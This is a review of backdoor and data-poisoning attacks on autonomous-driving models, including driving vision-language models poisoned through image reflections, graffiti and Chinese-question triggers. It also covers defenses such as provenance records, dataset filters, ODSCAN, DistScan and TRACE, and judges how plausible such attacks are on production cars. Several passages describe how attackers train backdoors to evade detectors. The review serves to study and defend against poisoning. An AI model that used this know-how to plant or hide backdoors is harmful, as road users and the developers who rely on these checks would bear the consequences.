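Some vision-language models for driving answer written questions about the camera images, such as what the car should do next. Two published attacks poison the data used to fine-tune such models, and both use DriveLM, a set of questions and answers about nuScenes scenes. Both attacks require control of the images and the answers. A supplier of fine-tuning data would have that control, as would anyone who fine-tunes an open model and publishes the result.

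Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, tried to delay the model's answer rather than falsify it. They overlaid faint reflections of objects such as bicycles and buses on the front-camera image in 10% of the training scenes. They also put irrelevant text, either a funny story or a notice that the model needs updating, before the correct answer in those scenes. They then fine-tuned two open models, Qwen2-VL and LLaMA-Adapter.

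The reflection brought out the extra words between 0% and 46% of the time, depending on the model, the object and the text. The share of images poisoned also made a large difference. For bicycle reflections and LLaMA-Adapter, success rose from 3% with 5% of the images poisoned to 71% with 20%. (The paper prints identical results for the two texts at every poison rate except 10%, so some of the numbers may be copying errors.) A backdoor trained on the front camera also worked on the rear camera, where success fell only from 43% to 37%.

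The researchers measured the delay in words rather than seconds. With motorbike reflections and the funny story, LLaMA-Adapter's average answer grew from 177 to 229 words. Only 28% of the answers contained the story, so if the others stayed the same length, those must have grown by nearly 190 words on average. That could take a model several seconds to write. The update notice was more effective in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the example in the paper is only ten words long and would add little delay. Either delay matters only if the car waits for the complete answer before acting.

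*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combines a trigger in the picture with one in the question. The picture trigger is graffiti that an image generator adds to a wall in the scene, and the question trigger is the use of Chinese instead of English. The backdoored model then adds the attacker's text to its answer. The table gives success rates on the larger of two versions of the DriveVLM model, both for the combined attack and for versions that use only one trigger.

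| Trigger | 2.5% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti and Chinese | 75% | 95% | 100% | 90% |
| Chinese only | 95% | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| Graffiti only | 5% | 10% | 20% | 12% |

At a poison rate of 2.5%, the attack succeeded 75% of the time. The paper's introduction pairs that poison rate with a 90% success rate, which is the average over three poison rates. Every individual success rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that the test had only about 20 triggered questions. If so, 75% means 15 of 20, and the difference between 90% and 95% is one question.

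The attack's success comes almost entirely from the Chinese question. This makes it less of a threat to a car, because somebody at the roadside can paint a wall but cannot change the language of the car's questions, which its own software would normally write. A passenger who can talk to the model could ask in Chinese. On the smaller version of DriveVLM, graffiti alone did reach 65% with 10% of the data poisoned. Wang and colleagues attribute the graffiti's general weakness to DriveVLM's frozen CLIP encoder, which largely ignores changes in local texture. An attacker who supplied the encoder could train it to respond to the graffiti, though nobody appears to have tried this on a driving model.

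Both teams scored written answers about recorded scenes instead of testing their attacks in closed-loop driving, so the results don't show whether a car would brake late or take a wrong path.

### Malicious code and malicious weights

Opening a downloaded model can also compromise the computer it is opened on. PyTorch, the software most researchers use to train networks, has traditionally saved models in a Python format called pickle, which can contain instructions as well as numbers. Loading such a file can run a command that steals passwords or installs other software. The Python code that often comes with a model carries the same risk. If the malicious code runs on a training server, it could change labels or weights there to plant a backdoor in the company's own models.

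Engineers have good defenses against malicious code in model files. Scanners search a file for calls to dangerous functions, and Hugging Face scans uploaded models this way. A newer format, safetensors, stores only numbers with their names and shapes, so loading it runs no code from the file.

None of this detects a backdoor in the weights. A poisoned ResNet-50 has the same layers and the same number of weights as a clean one, and every value is an ordinary number. Converting it to safetensors preserves the backdoor. Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who posts a poisoned model on a site that imitates the original. Comparing the file with the real publisher's checksum would expose the copy, but it doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker, or if an honest publisher trained on poisoned web data.

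A team has to study how a model behaves to find a backdoor in its weights, and an encoder is harder to test than a finished classifier. Many detection methods search for a trigger that pushes images toward one class, but an encoder has no classes until somebody builds a task on top of it, as *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* points out. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines each incoming image instead. The software covers more and more of the image and records the encoder's features at each step. It flags the image if the features fall into more than one cluster, which tends to happen when the covering hides a trigger.

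## Checks on the data and the trained model

By the time software such as *BackdoorIDS* examines an incoming image, any backdoor is already in the model. A developer can try to catch it earlier by recording where every file came from, searching the training data for poison and testing the finished model before release.

### Checksums, signatures and provenance records

The checksum function SHA-256 reduces a file of any size to a 256-bit string, and nobody has published a practical way to build a second file with the same string. A developer who has the correct checksum for a file can therefore tell whether the file has changed, but not what changed in it.

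An intruder who can replace a file can often replace the checksum stored next to it. Digital signatures address this. The car computes the checksum $H(x)$ of a recording $x$ and signs it with a private key $k$, which ideally never leaves a protected chip:

$$s = \mathrm{Sign}_k(H(x))$$

The server verifies $s$ with the matching public key. An intruder without $k$ can't produce a valid signature for an altered recording.

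A valid signature proves that a file hasn't changed since someone with the key signed it, but the file may already have been poisoned by then. If an attacker arranges two traffic cones beside the road, the car's recording of them gets a valid signature, and so does a false label that an annotator submits from the right account. A recording that the car's owner edits before the data logger signs it also gets a valid signature. Signing inside the camera leaves less opportunity for such edits than signing just before upload.

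An attacker could also resend an old clip, whose signature is still valid, unless the signed data includes a timestamp or sequence number. The attacker could instead delete clips, such as correctly labeled ones that would weaken a backdoor. Detecting deletions requires the sender to sign a list of everything in the batch.

Developers also change files for legitimate reasons. They compress frames, blur faces, crop images and correct labels, and each step produces a new checksum. A provenance record connects the versions by listing, for each step, the checksums of the input and output, the software version, the time and the account responsible. It would show if an administrator edited labels after the last review. It wouldn't expose the image-shrinking attack by Han and colleagues if the attacker supplied the altered footage, because every entry would be accurate. The file would be unchanged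 since delivery, the annotator would have labeled it honestly, and the developer would have used a standard shrinking function.

Checksums protect models in the same limited way. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes a proposal by Dumford and colleagues to recompute a model file's checksum periodically, which would reveal whether someone had replaced the weights on a server or in a car. It would not reveal a backdoor learned during training, because the first checksum would be computed from weights that already contain the backdoor, and later checksums would match it.

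In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) summarize TrojAI, a US intelligence research program on backdoors. They consider it impractical for any single organization to fully vet outside datasets and pretrained models, and recommend combining provenance checks with careful data sourcing, input filtering and monitoring.

### Searching a dataset for poison

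Most dataset filters train a model on the suspect data, then look for examples that the model treats differently from others with the same label.

Activation clustering works on one class at a time. The software runs every example labeled "speed limit" through the trained network, records the output of the last hidden layer and compresses it to a few numbers. A standard clustering algorithm then splits the examples into two groups. In a clean class, the split is usually fairly even and means little. In the attack by Gu and colleagues, the network would recognize real speed-limit signs by their design and the poisoned stop signs by their yellow square, so the poisoned signs should form a small, separate group. The developer inspects or deletes that group and retrains the network.

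Spectral signatures don't require separate groups. If $h_i$ is the feature vector of example $i$ and $\bar h$ is the average for its class, the software finds the direction $v$ in which the class varies most and scores each example by

$$s_i = \big(v^\top (h_i - \bar h)\big)^2$$

The developer deletes the examples with the highest scores. This works if the poison is the main reason the class varies. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned, the average features of its clean and poisoned examples are a distance $d$ apart, and the ordinary variance in that direction is $\sigma^2$. The total variance in that direction is then

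$$\sigma^2 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,d^2$$

In the truck-to-deer attack that Dey and Islam studied, about a fifth of the images labeled "deer" had false labels, so $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ was about 0.16. If a fleet dataset had 300 poisoned examples among a million speed-limit signs, the product would be 0.0003, and the poison would have to be about 23 times as far from the clean examples to add the same variance. How well these filters work therefore depends on the share of poison in a class, whereas the backdoor's success may depend only on the number of poisoned examples.

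Even when a large share of the data is poisoned, the filters can delete many correctly labeled images. Dey and Islam counted how many such images each method deleted to catch 90% of the false labels among CIFAR-10's 50,000 images.

| Method | Clean images lost, truck to deer | Clean images lost, dog to cat |
|---|---|---|
| Class averages on DINOv2 features | 69 | 2,082 |
| SPECTRE | 8,555 | Never caught 90% |
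| Activation clustering | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| Spectral signatures | 11,145 | Never caught 90% |
| The trained model's loss on each image | 14,382 | 29,393 |

This attack is a hard case for every method except the first because it changes only labels, so the training images contain no trigger that could distinguish the poisoned ones. The filters might work better against an attack that uses a pasted sticker as its trigger.

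Features from an outside encoder such as DINOv2 helped the methods that compare an image with its label, but they made activation clustering worse. For the dog-to-cat attack, the clustering score within the target class fell from 0.903 to 0.122, where random guessing would score 0.5. Activation clustering relies on a difference that the poisoned model has learned, and DINOv2 was not trained on the poisoned data.

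### What changes with road scenes

For an image classifier, a filter for poisoned data checks one feature vector and one label per picture. The object detector SSD outputs 8,732 candidate boxes per image, while a photograph in the COCO dataset contains about eight real objects. A developer could compute features for each labeled box and filter those, but if an attacker has deleted a pedestrian's box, there is no box to examine. The pedestrian becomes part of the background, the largest and most varied class in the dataset, where a few hundred unusual examples would hardly affect its variance.

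The labels for lane detectors and path planners are lists of points, not classes, so the software can't sort examples by class before it looks for outliers. It could group frames by how sharply the road bends, but a frame with a false lane line bending left would be grouped with real left-hand bends. To catch it, the filter would have to detect that the line doesn't match the picture, which is a different test from finding an unusual feature vector.

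The most serious problem with filters that delete outliers is probably that they would also remove many rare but legitimate scenes. An overturned truck or a person in a costume looks unlike the rest of its class, and fleet operators work hard to collect such scenes.

### A 1% false-alarm rate on ten million frames

Suppose 300 of ten million frames are poisoned, and a filter catches 90% of the poisoned frames but also flags 1% of the clean ones. Both rates are invented and are much better than most of those in the table above.

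| | Poisoned frames | Clean frames |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 270 | 99,997 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 9,899,703 |

About one in 371 flagged frames is poisoned. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each flagged frame would need roughly 836 hours, and might well miss a poisoned frame with a correct label after seeing hundreds of harmless frames in a row. The false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.0027% for half the flagged frames to be poisoned.

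The developer could skip the review and delete everything flagged. That would remove only 1% of the data, but the lost frames would include many of the rare events. The 30 poisoned frames that remain could also be enough for a backdoor, since Han and colleagues needed only 20 in their small lane dataset.

A second filter would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. With the same error rates, it would reduce the flagged frames to 243 poisoned and about 1,000 clean ones, which people could easily review. But two filters that both look for unusual examples will tend to flag the same unusual scenes.

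### Reconstructing the trigger

A developer can also ignore the dataset and scan the trained model, which is usually the only option for a downloaded one. The scan searches for a small patch that changes the model's answers in a consistent way. For a classifier $f$, the software adjusts a mask $m$, which says where the patch goes, and a pattern $p$, which says what it looks like, to minimize

$$L\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p),\, c_t\big) + \beta\,\|m\|_1$$

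The first term is small when the model assigns the target class $c_t$ to the patched images $x$, and the second penalizes large patches. The software repeats the search for every pair of true class and target class. A patch that makes the model classify every stop sign as a speed-limit sign should be large for a clean model and small for a backdoored one. If one pair needs an exceptionally small patch, that suggests a backdoor.

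This search works poorly on object detectors. *Django* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) examined a model with a known trigger and found that the trigger affected only about 10 of the 84 candidate boxes around an object. The other boxes dominated the average, so it gave the search little useful direction. Django gives more weight to boxes that are close to switching class and less to those that have already switched or barely respond. It also narrows down the class pairs before the search, using the fact that a backdoored detector leans slightly toward the target class even on clean images. On a set of synthetic traffic signs, this reduced the average number of pairs from 2,602 to 47.

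The same research group then built *ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a scanner that searches only near existing objects and can reconstruct triggers of various shapes. Because a well-chosen patch can also fool a clean detector, ODSCAN flags a model only if the reconstructed patch works at least 60% of the time and the detector reports the false class with at least 80% confidence. It needs the model's weights and about 20 clean images per class, and took around seven minutes per model in a TrojAI competition.

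In its main test, ODSCAN caught 95.35% of all the backdoored TrojAI models and wrongly flagged 5.88% of the clean ones. Django's average score on 168 models was 0.913, where the score is the probability that it ranks a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. The synthetic traffic signs are the closest either test came to driving. In the table, precision is the share of flagged models that had a backdoor.

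| Detector design | Django, caught | Django, precision | ODSCAN, caught | ODSCAN, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 100% | 80% | 87.5% | 18.75% |
| Faster R-CNN | 75% | 86% | 91.7% | 12.5% |
| DETR | 87.5% | 87.5% | 100% | 0% |

ODSCAN's percentages for traffic signs correspond to 40 of 43 backdoored models caught and 5 of 48 clean ones flagged. The false-alarm rate of about 10% is nearly twice the overall figure, but with so few models, one more or one fewer error would change the rates noticeably. False alarms are easier to tolerate when checking models than when checking a dataset. If one of 100 downloaded models has a backdoor, ODSCAN's overall rates imply about six false alarms, and a team can investigate the seven or so flagged models.

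Reese and colleagues call trigger reconstruction arguably the program's most successful approach, but warn that it assumes a small, consistent trigger. They also describe "natural" trojans, weaknesses a model develops by itself when it learns a misleading shortcut. A scan can find such a weakness in a model that nobody attacked, so a positive result doesn't prove sabotage, though a carmaker may need to fix the weakness either way.

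The program also tried to detect backdoors from statistics of the weights alone. This method is fast but needs many example models of a similar design, both clean and backdoored. Cheng and colleagues report that the best score from weight analysis was only 0.694 in the harder of the two object-detection rounds.

### When two tests of ODSCAN disagree

Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that ODSCAN caught none of their backdoored detectors (*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, 2026). One of their three attacks makes the detector label every object in the image as the class the attacker chose. Cheng and colleagues had tested ODSCAN on the same type of attack and reported that it caught 90% to 100% of the models, depending on the design.

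The difference probably comes from the triggers and the data. Cheng and colleagues used synthetic traffic signs. Wang and colleagues used everyday photographs and triggers of unknown size and style, including chessboard patterns, and say that ODSCAN's search assumes a patch of one solid color. Cheng and colleagues did reconstruct more complicated patterns, such as a hollow circle, but they gave the scanner the correct target class first. ODSCAN therefore seems reliable mainly against triggers like those it was designed for, and a clean result is little evidence that a model has no other kind of trigger.

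The 2026 paper proposes a test called DistScan that doesn't look for a trigger. Before a detector removes duplicate and weak boxes, it has a long list of tentative predictions. DistScan collects these on a few hundred clean images and calculates the share $P_c$ that belongs to each class $c$. It compares these shares with the share $R_c$ of each class among the training labels:

$$D = \tfrac12 \sum_c P_c \log\frac{P_c}{M_c} + \tfrac12 \sum_c R_c \log\frac{R_c}{M_c}, \qquad M_c = \tfrac12(P_c + R_c)$$

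$D$ is zero if the two sets of shares match. Backdoor training tends to shift the predictions toward or away from certain classes, even on clean images, so a large $D$ is suspicious.

DistScan correctly classified 96.99% of models on average. It raised no false alarms in 11 of the 12 combinations of attack, dataset and detector, and one among 18 clean models in the other. But the researchers chose each threshold to maximize accuracy on the models they were testing, which inflates the result. The method is also sensitive to its settings. For Faster R-CNN on COCO, raising the minimum confidence for a prediction from 0.0005 to 0.001 cut average accuracy from 95% to 68%. On PASCAL VOC, another collection of everyday photographs, average accuracy fell from 96% to 68% when the researchers tested the same detector design on whole photographs instead of cropped objects.

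The attacks were also drastic. Wang and colleagues kept only backdoored models whose detection score fell from above 0.6 to below 0.05 when the trigger appeared, so these models got nearly everything in the scene wrong. On further attacks and detector designs, including more targeted attacks, DistScan averaged 0.87, compared with 0.58 for ODSCAN. A few hundred false labels among millions would shift a driving model's class shares much less, and nobody appears to have tried DistScan on driving data.

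### Testing frames while the model runs

*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRACE, which checks individual images for triggers using only the detector's outputs. TRACE is based on the observation that a detector relies partly on an object's surroundings. A clean detector, for example, is less confident about a car that seems to be inside a volcano. If a trigger makes the detector report a person who isn't there, its confidence in that false person tends to stay the same against any background.

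TRACE blends about 30 different backgrounds faintly into an image and measures how much the detector's confidence in each object varies. Detectors recognize triggers against almost any background, but the same is true of stop signs. TRACE excludes such objects by comparing them with reference pictures of their class.

This can't expose a trigger that makes objects vanish, because there is no detection to measure. For that, TRACE turns the stop sign's stability into an advantage. It pastes a small stop sign at many positions in the image. On a clean image the detector finds the sign nearly everywhere. Close to a vanishing trigger, confidence in the sign drops, and when the sign covers the trigger, the missing objects can reappear. The final score combines the two variations,

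$$\text{score} = \sigma(V_{\text{patch}}) - \sigma(V_{\text{background}})$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes each value into the range from 0 to 1. A high score means that the image probably contains a trigger.

TRACE averaged an F1 score of 0.880 and a ranking score of 0.897 across seven attacks. Its averages on synthetic traffic signs were slightly higher, at 0.899 and 0.914. Its lowest scores on the signs, 0.825 and 0.853, were for triggers that combined ordinary objects, like the person and umbrella in *CIS-BA*.

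Zhang and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate. If half the test images had triggers and both kinds of error were equally common, an F1 score of 0.88 would mean false alarms on about 12% of clean images. At ten frames a second, TRACE would then raise more than one false alarm per second. The recommended settings also imply about 80 extra runs of the detector for each image, too many for a moving car. A developer could more plausibly run TRACE on recorded drives to find frames with triggers after training a suspect model.

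An attacker who controls training can make a backdoor harder for TRACE to detect. When Zhang and colleagues trained a backdoor to mimic how clean images behave in both tests, TRACE's ranking score against false objects fell to 0.620, not far above guessing, while the backdoor still worked 73% of the time. They present the reduced attack success as a sign of TRACE's resistance, but an attacker might gladly accept a lower success rate in exchange for being harder to detect.

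### Removing a backdoor

The simplest repair is further training on clean data, which erased some backdoors in earlier experiments but left others largely intact. According to *BadDet+*, the only removal method designed for object detectors comes from *Towards Robust Object Detection* (2024). It applies to two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN, in which one part proposes regions and another classifies them. The method looks for disagreement between the two parts. Wang and colleagues tested its detection step on their whole-scene attacks. It detected none of the backdoors that fill a scene with false objects. On COCO, it detected 83% of the backdoors that change every object's class, but it also flagged 67% of the clean models.

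If a scan has reconstructed the trigger, the developer can paste it onto clean images, keep the correct labels and train the model to ignore it. Reese and colleagues report that this approach cut attack success on text models from 98.7% to 5.8%. On a detector, success would depend on how closely the reconstructed patch matches the real one, because attackers can train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger. Reese and colleagues say that removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance is still an unsolved problem, and that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

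If the developer can find the poison, deleting it and retraining from scratch is more reliable. Deleting only part of it may achieve little. In one of Dey and Islam's experiments with an attacker who tried to evade detection, one check caught 45% of the false labels and another caught 28%, but the retrained models had almost the same attack success rate, 22% and 24%. The developer also can't take the usual shortcut of continuing from the latest release, because its weights have already learned the backdoor.

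### Tracing a failure to its batch

Provenance records are most useful after something has gone wrong. Suppose a test driver reports that the car ignored a pedestrian beside a blue tarp, and engineers search the training set and find 500 frames of pedestrians next to tarps. In 140 of those frames, the pedestrian has no bounding box.

| Source | Frames found | Missing boxes | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
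| One batch from an annotation firm | 130 | 126 | 97% |
| All other batches | 370 | 14 | 4% |

The records identify one batch, and the edit log may identify one account or version of the labeling tool. Neither proves intent, since a badly written instruction could produce the same pattern. The engineers can relabel the batch, check everything else the account touched and go back to a model trained before the batch arrived. They also need to find anything the batch affected indirectly, such as a labeling model trained on it and the labels that model produced.

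If nobody can identify the trigger in the data, the developer could retrain without half of the batches, see whether the failure remains, and keep halving. If only one of 1,024 batches were poisoned, the developer would find it in ten rounds, but each round requires training a driving model again. Pallakonda and colleagues found that a backdoor's strength can vary widely between training runs on the same data, so chance could also mislead the search. If the attacker spread the poison over many batches, each half might contain enough to create the backdoor.

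In federated learning, the server can trace a failure only to a vehicle's updates, and only if it stored them. In *STDLens*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2023) address this problem for object detectors. They warn that a few compromised participants can plant a backdoor, and that defenses that cluster updates make errors.

### Which check covers which channel

The table includes the annotation audits, robust aggregation and cross-sensor comparisons from earlier sections. "Untested" means there appears to be no published test of that combination. If a result doesn't come from driving data, the cell gives the source.

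| Check | Annotation firms | Automatic labels | Fleet footage | Federated updates | Public datasets | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures, checksums and provenance | Catch edits after delivery; miss labels that were false on delivery | Catch a replaced labeling model; miss its mistakes | Catch edits after signing; miss staged scenes | Catch unregistered senders; miss poisoned updates | Catch altered copies; miss a poisoned original | Catch altered copies; miss the publisher's own backdoor |
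| Annotation audits | Catch frequent false labels; often miss rare ones | Catch errors in the sample; miss the rest | Miss poison with correct labels | No frames to audit | Catch frequent false labels; often miss rare ones | No data to audit |
| Dataset filters | Catch concentrated false labels in tiny images, at a high cost; untested on driving | Untested | No better than random inspection on trajectories; untested on camera frames | No frames to search | Untested on driving datasets | No data to search |
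| Robust aggregation | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Catches enlarged updates; misses some that resemble honest ones | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Cross-sensor agreement | Could catch missing boxes; misses wrong sign classes; untested on poison | Could catch missing boxes; misses wrong sign classes; untested on poison | Misses real objects that every sensor sees | Untested | Could catch missing boxes if the set includes lidar; untested on poison | Untested |
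| Trigger reconstruction (Django, ODSCAN) | ODSCAN catches most object-pair triggers on synthetic signs; untested on lane lines | Untested | Untested on maneuvers | Untested | Catches most patches on synthetic signs; misses some whole-scene attacks | Catches most patches in complete detectors; cannot scan a backbone alone |
| Class shares (DistScan) | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested on driving datasets | Catches most whole-scene attacks on everyday photographs |
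| Changed backgrounds (TRACE) | Catches many object-pair triggers on synthetic signs | Untested | Untested | Untested | Catches most patches on synthetic signs | Catches most patches; misses many if the attacker trained against it |
| Further training on clean data | Weakened one lane backdoor slightly | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested at a carmaker's scale | Removes some backdoors; misses those built to survive it |

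## How plausible an attack on production vehicles is

In 2024, Fernández Llorca and colleagues knew of no poisoning incident involving an autonomous vehicle, either from the media or from earlier research. The NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), a risk assessment by EU member states, the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reports no recorded attack directly on the AI inside vehicles. The experts the group consulted still considered such attacks plausible, and the group warns that one would be difficult to prove or attribute.

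### How much the silence proves

The closest thing to a known case comes from *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), an anonymous survey of 139 machine learning practitioners. One respondent wrote that a partner company's labelers felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work, which harmed the models. The survey doesn't identify the industry, and nothing suggests that the labelers planted a backdoor. Another reported poisoning case was too vague to assess. Two respondents described image-recognition errors that led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths, but they doubted the errors were deliberate.

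How much the lack of a confirmed case proves depends on how likely a backdoor is to become public. Suppose we start with a probability $p$ that somebody has planted one in a production model, and that a planted backdoor would have come to light by now with probability $d$. If no case has come to light, the probability becomes

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + 1 - p}$$

A $d$ of 80% might suit a backdoor that an attacker had used to cause many similar crashes, and it lowers an invented starting value of 10% to about 2%. A $d$ of 5% suits a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet, and it lowers the same starting value only to 9.5%. The silence is therefore good evidence against widespread use but very weak evidence against dormant backdoors.

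A backdoor that caused a single crash could also escape notice. Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain that police often stop after documenting the scene and the damage, conducting interviews and noting traffic violations. A deeper investigation may need data from several devices in the car, and the manufacturer's help to read it. Investigators may lack training in automated driving, and the designs are proprietary. Even if they found that the car had failed to detect a pedestrian, they would have little reason to suspect the training data.

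### What practitioners report about access

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 AI practitioners to test what researchers assume about attackers. About 9% worked for carmakers or automotive suppliers. Of all respondents, 71.6% said outsiders could not access their training data, and 6.6% said it was public. Only 4.7% gave outsiders access to both the training data and the finished model's inputs, which a backdoor attack usually requires. With a car, outsiders can easily reach the model's inputs, since anyone can place an object in front of its cameras.

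The survey also asked how much training data came from public sources, as a rough measure of how much an outsider could alter. About 30% of respondents used no public data, and another 20% used less than 10%. Of 32 backdoor papers in an earlier review, 20 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. That range was the least common share of public data among respondents. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers can do more than is realistic.

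That criticism applies to several driving attacks, including the one by Chen and colleagues, which poisoned 10% of the data. It applies less to the attack by Han and colleagues, which needed to poison only 0.6% of a small dataset. The share needed could be far lower in a large dataset.

The survey is also weaker evidence about suppliers' access to training data than about strangers' access. It defined a third party as anyone, as opposed to a company's employees and clients, so a respondent whose data went to an annotation firm under contract could reasonably have answered that outsiders had no access. 48.1% of respondents said they fine-tuned models from third parties, while 24.3% used no such models. Third-party models therefore appear to be a more common opening for attackers than openly accessible training data.

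These figures may not describe carmakers well. Just over half of the respondents worked with inputs of at most 1,000 features, while a camera frame has millions of values. Companies with more AI experience tended to use less public data, although the correlation was weak (−0.24).

In the 2022 survey, the most common reason respondents gave for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders could not reach the data (14 replies). Eight doubted that an attacker would be motivated enough, and five relied on people to check the data. Respondents who reported knowing more about attacks on machine learning tended to worry more about them.

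### Reasons for concern and doubt

There is good reason for concern because many companies handle a carmaker's data, a few hundred poisoned frames might be enough to plant a backdoor, and one trained model can run in a whole fleet. But each car misbehaves only when it encounters the trigger. If an attacker sets up the trigger at one intersection, the backdoor endangers only the traffic there, even if a million cars carry it. To affect many cars at once, the attacker would need a common trigger, which test drives would probably reveal.

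Data selection keeps out most poison from strangers at the roadside, but not from annotation firms or the publishers of backbones.

Frequent retraining offers limited protection. Further training on clean data only slightly weakened the lane-detection backdoor by Liao and colleagues, and any poisoned frames left in the dataset would affect each new model. Retraining does leave the attacker unsure whether the next release will respond to the trigger, but if the public can buy the car, the attacker could test the trigger on one.

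Redundant sensors help if separate models interpret them, but if a single network combines camera and lidar data, false labels can teach it to ignore a pedestrian. Checking that sensors agree can also fail against a deliberate attack. Gupta and Passerone describe the frustum attack, in which an attacker spoofs lidar points at positions consistent with the camera image. Its developers tested it on five models that combine cameras and lidar in three ways. The attack targets trained models, so it shows a weakness in the cross-check but doesn't measure how well redundancy stops backdoors.

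Maps can help a car catch false readings of permanent objects. According to Fernández Llorca and colleagues, detailed driving maps include traffic lights, signs, crossings and lanes, so a car could notice that its camera model missed a mapped stop sign. A map can't reveal that the model missed a pedestrian, and it may be out of date at a construction site.

A separate check on planned paths, like Waymo's, can't protect a pedestrian whom every perception model has missed. It may also allow needless braking, because stopping is usually legal and physically possible. Nobody appears to have published a test of a backdoor against a production car's full set of sensors, maps and planning checks.

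The best reason to doubt that someone would poison training data to cause a single crash is probably that easier attacks exist. UCI Institute of Transportation Studies' *How Risky Are Cyber Security Threats Against Autonomous Vehicles?* identifies physical attacks that need no access to a vehicle's internal systems as the most critical and practical threats. Some have already worked on production cars. The NIS Cooperation Group describes a 2020 experiment in which researchers flashed a road sign for a split second in a digital billboard advertisement, causing a carmaker's driver-assistance system to stop the car suddenly in the middle of the road. Gupta and Passerone describe road patches that look like dirt but make a lane-centering system steer left, and reflective patches that affect sign recognition only when headlights shine on them.

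These attacks don't require poisoning a training set, which is slow and uncertain. But the attacker usually has to bring equipment or a specially designed pattern to the scene, and somebody may find it afterward. A backdoor's trigger can be an ordinary object, such as a pair of traffic cones, that wouldn't look suspicious to an investigator.

### From a wrong output to a crash

Most backdoor studies measure only how often the model produces the wrong output. For a crash, the rest of the car must also fail to correct the mistake, and the car must then hit something:

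$$P(\text{crash}) = P(\text{wrong output}) \times P(\text{not corrected}) \times P(\text{collision})$$

All three probabilities are conditional on the trigger being present, and the last two are also conditional on the earlier steps having happened. As an invented example, suppose an attack produces a wrong output 90% of the time, the car fails to correct 20% of those errors, and 25% of the uncorrected errors lead to a collision. The probability of a crash would then be 4.5%, far below the reported success rate of 90%.

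Fernández Llorca and colleagues rank attacks by how close the tests came to real driving. At level I, researchers attack a type of algorithm used in cars, but on an unrelated task. At level II, the task is relevant, such as reading traffic signs. Level III requires a test on a vehicle or similar testbed, and level IV requires a reported vulnerability in a vehicle on the road. None of the seven poisoning and backdoor studies they list reached level IV. Six were at level II, and one was at level III, a lane-detection backdoor on a small test vehicle, which matches the experiment by Han and colleagues.

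Several studies, including some published after that review, tested how a backdoor affects a vehicle's movement or tested one from a moving car.

| Study | What moved | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | A small ground vehicle outdoors | Steered the wrong way and hit trees | No success rate over repeated drives |
| Zhang, Zhu and colleagues | A real car with a lidar | Detector missed a parked sedan in 96% of frames | No test of whether the car would brake |
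| Chen and colleagues | A simulated car | Failed to reach its destination in up to 100% of tests | Model received positions and speeds instead of images |
| Kalra and colleagues | A car in a racing game | Average score fell from 833 to about −4,700 | Attacker could read the network's output probabilities |
| Burbano and colleagues | Simulated cars, and laboratory robots at 1 m/s | Crashed in up to 100% of tests | No separate system for evasive action |

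None of these experiments triggered a backdoor in a production car. Burbano and colleagues found that a driver wouldn't have to perform the trigger maneuver perfectly. Random errors of up to 0.6 m/s² in the attacking car's acceleration didn't reduce the number of crashes, and 60% of the crashes still occurred with errors of up to 1 m/s². They have started sharing a technical report with companies and regulators, but they didn't show that any company's controller had the backdoor.

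An attack on already trained models gives a better idea of what happens between a perception error and a collision. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) studies cars that share sensor data and so can receive false data from one another. In a closed-loop simulation, the attack made a vehicle in the next lane appear to be in the victim's lane. The victim braked unnecessarily on nine of 12 clear roads. On average, it lost 11.7 km/h, or 52% of its speed, in one second, which implies an initial speed of only about 22 km/h.

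In the opposite version, a stopped vehicle that slightly blocked the lane appeared to be outside it. In the worst case, the victim was still moving at 22 km/h a tenth of a second before impact. A backdoor that shifted a detected vehicle by the same amount could have similar effects on this driving system, but the experiment did not use a poisoned model.

Grosse and Alahi (2024), in *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles*, reviewed more than 170 papers and called for more research on whole systems and on attacks during training.

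### What different attackers would gain

The gains in the table are possibilities rather than documented motives, apart from the labelers' fear of automation.

| Attacker | Possible gain | Likely access | Simpler alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | Revenge, protest or a bribe | Labels, stored data or tools | Poor work or a data leak |
| Criminal | Extortion or insurance fraud | Usually none without a bribe or a break-in | Stealing data or cars |
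| Competitor | A rival's recall or loss of reputation | Perhaps through a shared supplier | Publicizing faults found by testing the rival's car |
| State | A hidden means of causing harm later | Can put pressure on companies under its control | A malicious update or remote command |

An insider has the easiest access but often little reason to plant a working backdoor. Workers who want to protest automation can label badly, as the survey respondent described. A backdoor would take more planning, and a labeler might never learn whether it had worked.

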